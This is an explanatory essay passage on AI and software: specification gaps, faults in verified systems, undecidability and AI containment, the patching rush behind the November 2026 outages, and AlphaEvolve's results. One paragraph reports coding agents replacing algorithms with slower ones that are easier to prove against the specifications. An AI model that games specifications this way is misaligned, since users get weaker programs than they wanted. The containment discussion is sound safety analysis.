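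The repaired specification still admits a program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in ascending order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and at a billion arrangements a second the program could take 77 years. To exclude such programs, Barrett and colleagues state a second theorem:

comparisons ≤ n × ⌈log₂ n⌉

Here n is the number of items and the brackets mean rounding up, so a list of 1,000 items needs at most 10,000 comparisons. The count relies on markers that a programmer places in the code by hand, and a misplaced marker would make the count wrong.

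Neither theorem limits how much memory the program uses. In a language that allows network access, a program could also sort the list correctly and send a copy of it to a stranger. Hickey proposes separate specifications for speed and memory, and someone could add another that forbids sending data. But nobody can prove that the specifications cover everything the user wants, because what the user wants isn't a mathematical object.

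Experts overlook gaps like these too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the items two lists share. It required the output to contain only items found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated method exposed the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. Bursuc and colleagues also found that a handful of specifications in their benchmark had trivial solutions.

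The automated method needs examples of correct outputs, and only the user can finally judge which outputs are correct. Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder that is designed to ask for few of these judgements. It generates several programs from one request, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a possible output is correct. If the program should find the items that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. A user who says no has made clear that each shared item should appear once. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

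A superintelligence might ask much better questions than TiCoder, or predict the answers. But it could not look up a decision the bank hasn't made yet, and the bank's fraud department and customer service may well want different things. A full specification can also become long enough to need careful review itself. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) lists the size and complexity of specifications among the limits of current tools for verifying AI-written code.

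### Faults in verified systems

Even a good specification rests on assumptions about everything outside the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, each with a machine-checked proof. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers and some returned wrong results to users.

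According to the paper, as quoted in a mailing-list post (Faria 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*), the bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. The researchers looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none in more than eight months. The proofs had evidently worked where they applied, but bugs in the shim layer could still crash a user's server.

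A specification can also guarantee too little. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a specification that doesn't require a system to carry out each request at most once. A payment system could be fully verified against such a specification and still charge a customer twice.

The proof in *seL4*, by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A verified compiler like CompCert can remove the assumption about the compiler. A superintelligence could go on to verify the code that starts the machine, the network software and the design of the processor, each time replacing an assumption with a proof. But a proof about a processor's design can't show that the factory made a particular chip without a flaw, or that a bank's computer will answer in the agreed format. People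 establish those facts by testing and inspection.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Other limits come from mathematics. Turing proved that no program can always tell whether a program will stop, a task known as the halting problem. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to predict whether P would stop when given its own code. D would then run forever if H predicts that P would stop, and stop if H predicts that P would run forever. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts it will do, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

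Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what a program computes rather than how its code looks. No program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property, for example "sorts every list correctly". Given any program P and input x, we can build a program Q that runs P on x, discards the result and then merge-sorts the list Q was given. Q sorts every list correctly if P stops on x, and otherwise never reaches the sort. A program that could always decide whether another program sorts correctly would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

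Both theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could follow a program until it either stopped or repeated a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and no computer could work through them all.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to harm. If the merge sort in Q is replaced with something that hurts people, and running P is harmless by itself, then Q does harm exactly if P stops on x. A program that could always tell whether another program would harm anyone could therefore solve the halting problem, so harmlessness is undecidable. The researchers also argue that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it strictly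 would mean simulating all of that in advance, which they consider impossible in theory as well as in practice.

The argument is valid, but it concerns judging arbitrary programs, and a developer can choose which program to write. Nobody who wanted a sorting program would start it with an unrelated program P that might never stop. A superintelligence could write a plain merge sort, which is easy to prove correct, and if it couldn't prove a cleverer design correct, it could try another. Languages such as Lean enforce part of this approach by requiring a proof that potentially endless loops will stop, which makes some useful programs awkward to write.

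Agents already choose some programs because they are easier to prove correct. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, compared with 201 for the originals. The simpler versions were less efficient, and if a specification has no speed requirement, an agent can satisfy it with a program that is easier to verify but slower for the user.

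Choosing only programs that are easy to prove correct isn't always possible. A web browser has to run code that strangers wrote, and although it can confine that code, it can't run only programs that are easy to check. Even a very short program can be hard to check. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, runs forever only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true, so proving that it never stops means proving the conjecture.

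The main obstacle to proving a program harmless is probably specifying what harmless means, rather than undecidability. A sorting program can be specified in one line, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers what people care about. A superintelligence might write only programs it could verify and still have no definition of harmlessness to verify them against. Safety proposals that rely on proofs face the same problem.

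### Whether people would still read the code

Hickey argues that people should stop reading a program's code if a checker guarantees that it meets its specification. They would instead read the specification, which might be 25 lines long, and agents would discard and regenerate the thousands of lines of code and proof whenever the specification changed. He estimates that this would cut human review by more than 90%, but he hasn't measured it, and parts of the scheme exist only as a proposal.

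Code that nobody reads could look very different. Programmers use descriptive names, divide programs into modules and avoid repetition partly so that other people can follow and safely change their work. Hickey expects agents to write long, repetitive code, already optimized for the processor, in a minimal language designed for proofs. To stop an agent from using an empty or contradictory specification, automatic checks would confirm that at least one input and output satisfy it, and that the proof fails when faults are added to the code.

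People would then read only the specification, and experts misjudged the specification in Lahiri's example. Someone reading the code might notice that the sorting program also sends its data to a stranger, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. Readable code also helps people find out whether the specification, an assumption or the hardware is to blame when a verified system misbehaves. Barrett and colleagues want their tools to verify everyday code in a language that looks like pseudocode, the informal notation used in textbooks, so that people can understand it easily.

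AI-written proofs may keep some structure even if no human reads them. In the projects that agents completed in the Vero tests, auxiliary theorems made up around 70% of the proof text, and nearly every project used at least one of them in the proofs of several specifications. Dividing a problem into reusable parts seems to help current agents much as it helps people. A superintelligence that could hold millions of lines in mind at once might have less need to do so.

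A superintelligence could also deliver two versions of a program, one for people to read and one for the machine to run, with a proof that they behave the same. The C compiler CompCert already does something close to this. Programmers read the C source, the processor runs machine code that hardly anyone looks at, and a theorem relates the behaviour of the two. Whether a superintelligence would write readable code may therefore depend mostly on whether its users ask for it. Even then, a short, well-organised program could be hard to follow if it relied on mathematics that no human had learned.

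## Repairing and replacing the software already in use

Hardly any of the software in use today has been proved correct, and much of it is decades old. A superintelligence might find and repair nearly every flaw in it, or rewrite the old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes. This is conjecture, but today's AI systems already find flaws so quickly that organisations struggle to install the repairs. Officials blamed the rush of repairs for some of the computer failures that hit the United States in November 2026.

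### From a flaw to an installed repair

Suppose the bank has a server that receives messages from its cash machines. Each message begins with its own length, and the program copies that many bytes into a space that holds only 64. Repairing this flaw takes five steps.

1. Find the flaw. The program never checks the stated length, so a longer message would overwrite whatever comes next in memory.
2. Confirm it. Someone sends a 200-byte message to a test server to see whether it crashes or lets the sender take control. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless because another part of the program blocks them.
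3. Write the patch. One new line rejects any message longer than 64 bytes.
4. Test the patch against everything that depends on the program. An old model of cash machine turns out to send 70 bytes. The extra six have always landed in unused memory, so nobody noticed, but the patch would cut these machines off.
5. Deploy it. Engineers install the patch on one group of servers after another, restart them and watch for trouble.

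An AI system can do the first three steps with little more than the program's code. The fourth also requires information about the old cash machines, which may not appear anywhere in the code.

### What AI systems have found

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, tested how well AI could find and patch software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered automatic systems. A patch counted only if it removed the flaw and the program still worked. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

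Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, found far more security flaws. Mozilla had earlier fixed 22 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in its Firefox browser. In a single later release, it fixed 271 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. The searches differed in scope, so the numbers give only a rough comparison of the models' abilities. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, which suggests that the model has human-level skill but can apply it on a much larger scale. When Mythos Preview was announced, more than 99% of the flaws it had found in various programs were still unpatched.

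Nobody knows how many flaws remain, but there is a way to estimate it. If two independent searches find 100 flaws each and 50 of them are the same, each search has found about half of what there is to find, so the total is about 200:

total ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Two AI models with similar training probably miss similar flaws, which would make this estimate too low. A superintelligence might find kinds of flaws that neither model nor any human would recognise. Rice's theorem rules out a method that finds every flaw in every possible program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding nearly all the flaws in Firefox.

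The number of patches has grown with the number of discoveries. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys cited in Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026). Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Mythos had exposed, which suggests how much work remains after the first three steps.

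### Translating C into Rust

Rewriting a program in Rust could remove many flaws at once. The cash-machine flaw is a memory error, which is easy to make in C, the language of most operating systems. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixes each year are memory errors. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects many of these errors, and a check while the program runs stops it from writing past the end of a space. The 200-byte message might still crash the server but couldn't take it over.

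DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to automate the rewriting and produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. This is hard because C programs pass around bare memory addresses. An address doesn't show how much space lies behind it, which parts of the program may change the contents, or when the space becomes free for other uses. A translator has to work this out from the rest of the program, because Rust's checks depend on it. A literal translation can avoid the problem by using Rust's "unsafe" mode, in which the compiler doesn't check such accesses, but that gives up most of the benefit.

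A system that could consider millions of lines of code at once would have a large advantage here. It could also run the old and new programs side by side and compare their outputs, much as Carlini's agents used GCC. But the old program contains mistakes. A faithful Rust version would have to accept the 70-byte messages, while a safe one would have to reject them or make more room. The translator can't tell from the code alone which of the old program's oddities someone relies on.

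Rust also fails to prevent many faults. It would not have stopped the bank's duplicate payments, which happen when two servers act in the wrong order, and probably would not have prevented either of the two largest failures of November 2026.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration's network, several large banks and the US National Security Agency. Many people suspected a coordinated attack. On 17 November, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the evidence pointed instead to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". He said AI was exposing flaws at unprecedented speed, and organisations were installing many fixes at once on systems never designed to take so many. He called this assessment preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack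 so far* notes that his statement didn't name the affected systems, give technical findings or establish a common cause.

| Organisation | What it said about the cause | Link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A dormant bug from a July fix, extra traffic and missing capacity | None known |
| FAA | A router installation that flooded the network | None, according to Warner |
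| JPMorgan Chase | No evidence of a cyberattack | Asserted by officials, without published technical findings |
| NSA | Service degraded during scheduled maintenance | Asserted by Warner's office, without published technical findings |

Microsoft has given the most detailed explanation. Its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, traces the failure to a fix the company made in July to its gateway servers, which direct traffic to services such as Outlook. The fix contained a bug involving a lock, which lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. (The bank's duplicate check needs such a lock.) Under heavy load, processes queued for the lock faster than it became free. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because they ran on older machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe.

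The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then, on 12 November, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, Teams, moved its traffic onto the same gateway while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and American demand reached its daily peak. When servers stalled, automatic systems sent their traffic to the others. Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each remaining one by about 16%, and losing 80% raises it to five times the normal level. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

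Engineers couldn't quickly undo the change because their usual tools for doing so didn't work on a bug that was several months old, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained in iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. They had to build a new update, then take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. It affected hundreds of British hospitals and clinics, some of which cancelled operations, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause. The July patch caused the outage, but Microsoft hasn't linked that patch to a flaw that AI found.

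The FAA's trouble began on 13 November, when a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's network, installed a new router at a small site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where fibre-optic cable was replacing copper wire. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports testimony that he had tried and failed to install it on 21 October, and that a fault on the main fibre line interfered with the router's configuration. He went ahead anyway. According to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*, the router then made around 1,000 connection attempts every five seconds, partly because an unnecessary setting was on by default.

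Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and departures stopped nationwide for more than four hours (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The parties still disagree about who was at fault. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames L3Harris for configuring the router wrongly, while L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. None of them blames a security patch. Warner also attributed this outage to physical upgrades (WTVR, *Warner on recent tech outages*).

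The evidence for a rush of patches comes from the banks and the NSA. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and to "the banking outages". Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. In *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*, Phillips (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent connected JPMorgan's outage with patching and compared the disruption to a sore arm after a vaccine. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reproduces a remark by Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said only that she suspected multiple patches at the NSA.

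These people may well be right, and some of them had inside information. But the head of the US bank regulator called JPMorgan's outage an isolated incident, and his agency planned to investigate further. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the disruptions to patching on a "much larger scale" but told Congress that nothing so far indicated they were related. Both statements can be true, because more patching overall can cause separate failures in unconnected systems.

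Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested instead that AI programs were rewriting their own code and overrunning older systems. He was repeating what an unnamed person in the technology industry had told him, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026). The accounts from Microsoft and the FAA contradict this theory for the two largest outages.

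### Twenty patches and a thousand

A small risk per patch becomes a large one when there are many patches. If each patch causes an outage with probability p, and the patches fail independently, the chance of at least one outage from n patches is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.5%, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Patches | Chance of at least one outage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 138 | 50% |
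| 1,000 | 99.3% |

An organisation that installed 20 patches in some period would therefore probably have had no outages. If it now installs 1,000 in the same period, it should expect about five. To return to the old level of risk, it would need to cut the failure rate per patch by a factor of 50, to about one in 10,000.

Patches don't really fail independently, because two that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. Twenty patches form 190 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. An organisation can catch some of the bad combinations before they affect customers by bundling patches and testing them together. But Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to fully test every update because there are so many.

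Installing fewer patches would also help. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in Head Topics. That is about 14 in every 1,000. At a risk of 0.5% per patch, installing 14 patches would carry a combined risk of only about 7%. But defenders don't know in advance which 14 flaws to patch, and better AI tools might let attackers use many of the others.

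### Which delays a superintelligence could remove

Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that an AI system may find a flaw in seconds without knowing "what else breaks when you fix it". A superintelligence might know. Microsoft's engineers didn't predict that the July fix would make processes pile up at the lock. In principle, someone could have worked this out from the fix's code, the specifications of the newer servers and the traffic records, all of which the company had. Greater intelligence would probably help most with predicting such side effects, although nobody has measured how much it could help.

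Microsoft may soon need such predictions. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that the company wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour, and that an earlier fix took five to six days. Slow deployment gives engineers a chance to notice a fault while it affects only a few customers, but it didn't help with the July fix, which took several weeks to spread and then worked for months. With only an hour to watch, engineers would miss even more faults of this kind unless they could predict them.

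The FAA's failure would have been harder to predict by reasoning alone. A careful reader of the configuration might have noticed the unnecessary default setting, and the failed attempt in October was a warning. But 68 earlier installations of the same device had gone well, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*, and nobody knew that the fibre line was faulty. In Burke (2026), *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, Duffy explained that the flood of messages also destabilised Cisco equipment from 2001. Investigators took some of that equipment to a laboratory in Florida to find out how it behaves.

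A superintelligence could design better experiments and build a simulation from the results, but it would still need someone to measure the real hardware. After 25 years, two units of the same model may no longer behave alike. Engineers often can't test the complete system either. For example, there is only one national air traffic network, and it is always in use. Replacing the old equipment would eventually solve this problem, but the FAA's network failed while the agency was replacing old equipment.

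Other delays come from rules. A bank may forbid changes on the days when it pays out salaries, and a regulator may require a named person to approve any change to an air traffic system. A superintelligence could not shorten a fixed waiting period by being more intelligent. A long record of accurate predictions might persuade regulators to shorten it, but building that record would also take time.

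### Whether defenders or attackers gain

Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to rise, peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying problems, which would make the present disruption temporary. In this view, defenders have a lasting advantage because they can search their own code before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. Warner also thinks systems will end up safer. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, points to serious flaws that AI found in October and November in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages. It argues that without AI, those flaws might have led to much larger outages.

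Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, however, wrote in a letter quoted by Freedom Bunker that AI is making it easier to discover and exploit flaws and that "our defenses are not keeping pace". An attacker needs only one flaw and can stop after the second of the five steps, without having to make sure that old cash machines keep working. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. After the PHP flaws became public, government websites in several countries went offline.

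Much of this disagreement is about how fast defenders can complete the last two steps. Firefox updates itself on most users' computers within days, so its users probably gain from a system that finds every flaw, provided Mozilla uses the system before attackers do. Owners of equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues patches gain much less, because a flaw in it stays open until somebody replaces it. Steinhauer's peak will also come only if defenders remove flaws faster than programmers and coding agents add them, and both now write code faster than before.

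## How better software could speed up science and engineering

Scientists and engineers depend heavily on software, so a system that wrote much better programs could help them make discoveries faster. The benefit would depend on how much of their work is done on computers. A superintelligence might cut a simulation's running time from a month to a minute, but cells in a dish would still grow at their usual pace.

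### Where programming enters research

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks a certain protein. She starts by simulating how thousands of molecules would fit the protein, and a faster simulation lets her try more of them. The simulation uses basic methods such as matrix multiplication, so a faster method would speed up her program and many others. She then makes the most promising molecules and measures their properties. Software can run the instruments and interpret the measurements.

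Mathematics helps less directly. A theorem may show that a faster method exists or that none is possible, and a proof assistant can check the proof. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's growing mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine, engineering and other fields that rely on mathematics.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, shows how an AI system can find faster methods.

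### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that starts with a program and a way of scoring it.

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version of the program and returns a number. The first version can be crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks one of the better versions found so far and puts it in a prompt, together with a few others and their scores.
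3. A language model proposes an edit: some lines to remove and others to put in their place.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program. Easy tests can come first, so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. The new version and its score go into a database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones. The loop then returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying mutations and the scoring function determining which survive. Most mutations can be useless without doing harm. When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the original program instead of the best versions so far, the results got worse. They also got worse with a small model in place of the usual mixture of models, which suggests a superintelligence would do better still in the same loop.

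The loop needs automatic scoring, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. The specification problem arises even in mathematics, where people can state their goals in numbers, because a good scoring function can still be hard to write. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

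### Faster matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 8 multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so his method can be applied to the blocks and then again within them. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the schoolbook method.

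AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, over 15 rounds of mutation. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but some could not be applied to the blocks of larger matrices, and others could be only in a special arithmetic with two numbers. The new method works for the real and complex numbers that scientists use.

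Saving one multiplication in 49 is a reduction of 2%, but the saving compounds on larger matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times in succession, so the new method needs (48/49)^6, or about 88%, of Strassen's multiplications. That count excludes additions and the time spent moving numbers around in memory, so the program may not run 12% faster.

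The original version used complex numbers even to multiply real matrices. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed that need in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Nobody knows whether 47 multiplications would be enough, though few people believe 48 is the minimum, according to Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*.

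For very large matrices, mathematicians compare multiplication methods by an exponent. A method with exponent ω multiplies two n×n matrices in roughly n^ω steps, times a constant. The schoolbook exponent is 3 and Strassen's is about 2.81. By 2025 the record was 2.371339. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Even for matrices with a million rows, that would save only about 0.2% of the steps if the constants were equal. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) then lowered the exponent by another 0.00002.

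OpenAI's bound of 9/4, or 2.25, was a much bigger advance. If the constant factors were equal, multiplying million-row matrices would take about a fifth of the steps. OpenAI's proof showed that such methods exist but didn't construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), by outside researchers, shows how to construct them, which is good evidence that the bound is right.

None of these records has yet made anyone's simulation faster. A method with a lower exponent can have constants so large that it is faster only on matrices too big for any computer to store. A superintelligence might find methods that are fast at practical sizes, but we can't tell from the exponent whether they exist.

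### Savings in Google's computers and elsewhere

AlphaEvolve's engineering results are less famous and more immediately useful. One concerns the choice of machine for each job in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve found this rule for ranking the machines that have room:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. A is chosen because its score is higher. On B, the job would leave 56 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 cores to use it, so much of that memory might go unused.

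Google tested the rule in a simulator and then introduced it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, according to Novikov and colleagues. They preferred AlphaEvolve to training a neural network for the job, partly because engineers can read and debug a rule this short.

Other results were more modest. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but the company's existing design tools made the same improvement later in the process. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, though sometimes the improvement appeared only in the sixth decimal place.

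In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed what had followed. These are the company's own claims:

| Field | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Power grids | A model finds workable solutions to a power-flow problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Quantum computing | Circuits with a tenth of the previous error |
| Molecular simulation | About four times faster |
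| Delivery routes | 10.4% more efficient |

The molecular result, from the software company Schrödinger, would help the chemist most directly. One of Schrödinger's technical leads said faster simulation lets companies screen molecules "in days rather than months". Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

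### Why nobody can sort much faster

Some programs are already close to the best possible. Suppose a program sorts n different items by comparing two at a time. The items could start in any of n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the program must end up treating each order differently. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The program therefore needs

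2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!)

To sort a list by comparing two items at a time, a program must make enough comparisons to distinguish every possible order. Three items have 6 possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only 4, so some orders take a third. By the same reasoning, sorting 1,000 items takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 8,977, so a superintelligence could reduce the worst case by at most 5%.

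The proof covers only methods that compare items. To sort a million people by age in years, a program can count how many are 0, 1, 2 and so on, without comparing any two people. A cleverer programmer may spot such shortcuts more often. But any sorting program still has to read every item, so there is always a minimum amount of work.

The exponent for matrix multiplication can't fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries and the computer must write them down. There could still be a good deal of room for improvement between 2.25 and 2. For most problems that matter to scientists, nobody has proved a useful lower bound, so we don't know how far today's programs are from the best possible ones.

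### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI systems may also help to prove where such limits lie. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the proof is correct, no fast method for many optimisation problems can guarantee better approximate answers than the best known methods do, unless a huge class of seemingly hard problems turns out to be easy.

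OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced roughly one family of results for every eleven. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each family would have taken the equivalent of over 30 hours, which is still very little for a research result. Most results followed a fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions. People also edited one of them, a paper on the function behind the Riemann Hypothesis, to make it more readable.

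Mathematicians haven't yet checked most of this. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The number in the title is lower because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication, when someone found a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI says results without a Lean version may contain mistakes.

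News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI's independent advisory group of mathematicians has approved the company's mathematical results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the group confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times says it has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, because the group described publication as the start of a process and said that people need time to understand the results and fit them into existing mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

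Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or that the model found it without help. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Engadget, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. There is some reason for caution, because experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

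Faster mathematics could also make mathematicians more secretive. Terence Tao, who has worked with AlphaEvolve, warns that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would leave both people and AI systems with less to build on.

### Results in biology

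Biologists can't check a discovery in Lean, so they depend more on laboratory tests. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. Some of the best designs attached several times more tightly than any previously published. Two outside firms made and tested them, which is stronger evidence than a company's own measurements. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that designing a binder from scratch used to take months per target, and physical tests still take weeks whatever the software.

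Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5 a laboratory's raw files from two standard chemical measurements, with two sentences of instructions. Claude returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The company says in *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* that its current models analyse biological data about as well as human experts, and that the newest have solved many problems that a panel of experts could not.

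In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. Both statements could be true, but if Claude started from the group's four years of laboratory work, the case is poor evidence that an AI system can do without such work.

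### Amdahl's law

How much better software could speed up a whole project depends on what else the project involves. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this basic argument in 1967 about machines with several processors.

Let a job take 1 unit of time, and let p be the share of it that better software can speed up. If software makes that part s times as fast, the part takes p/s instead of p. The rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speedup:

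S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If computation takes up 20% of a ten-year drug programme, infinitely fast computers would save two years. The other eight years would remain, so the programme would go only 1.25 times as fast.

| Share p | Speedup if s = 10 | Speedup if s is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
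| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
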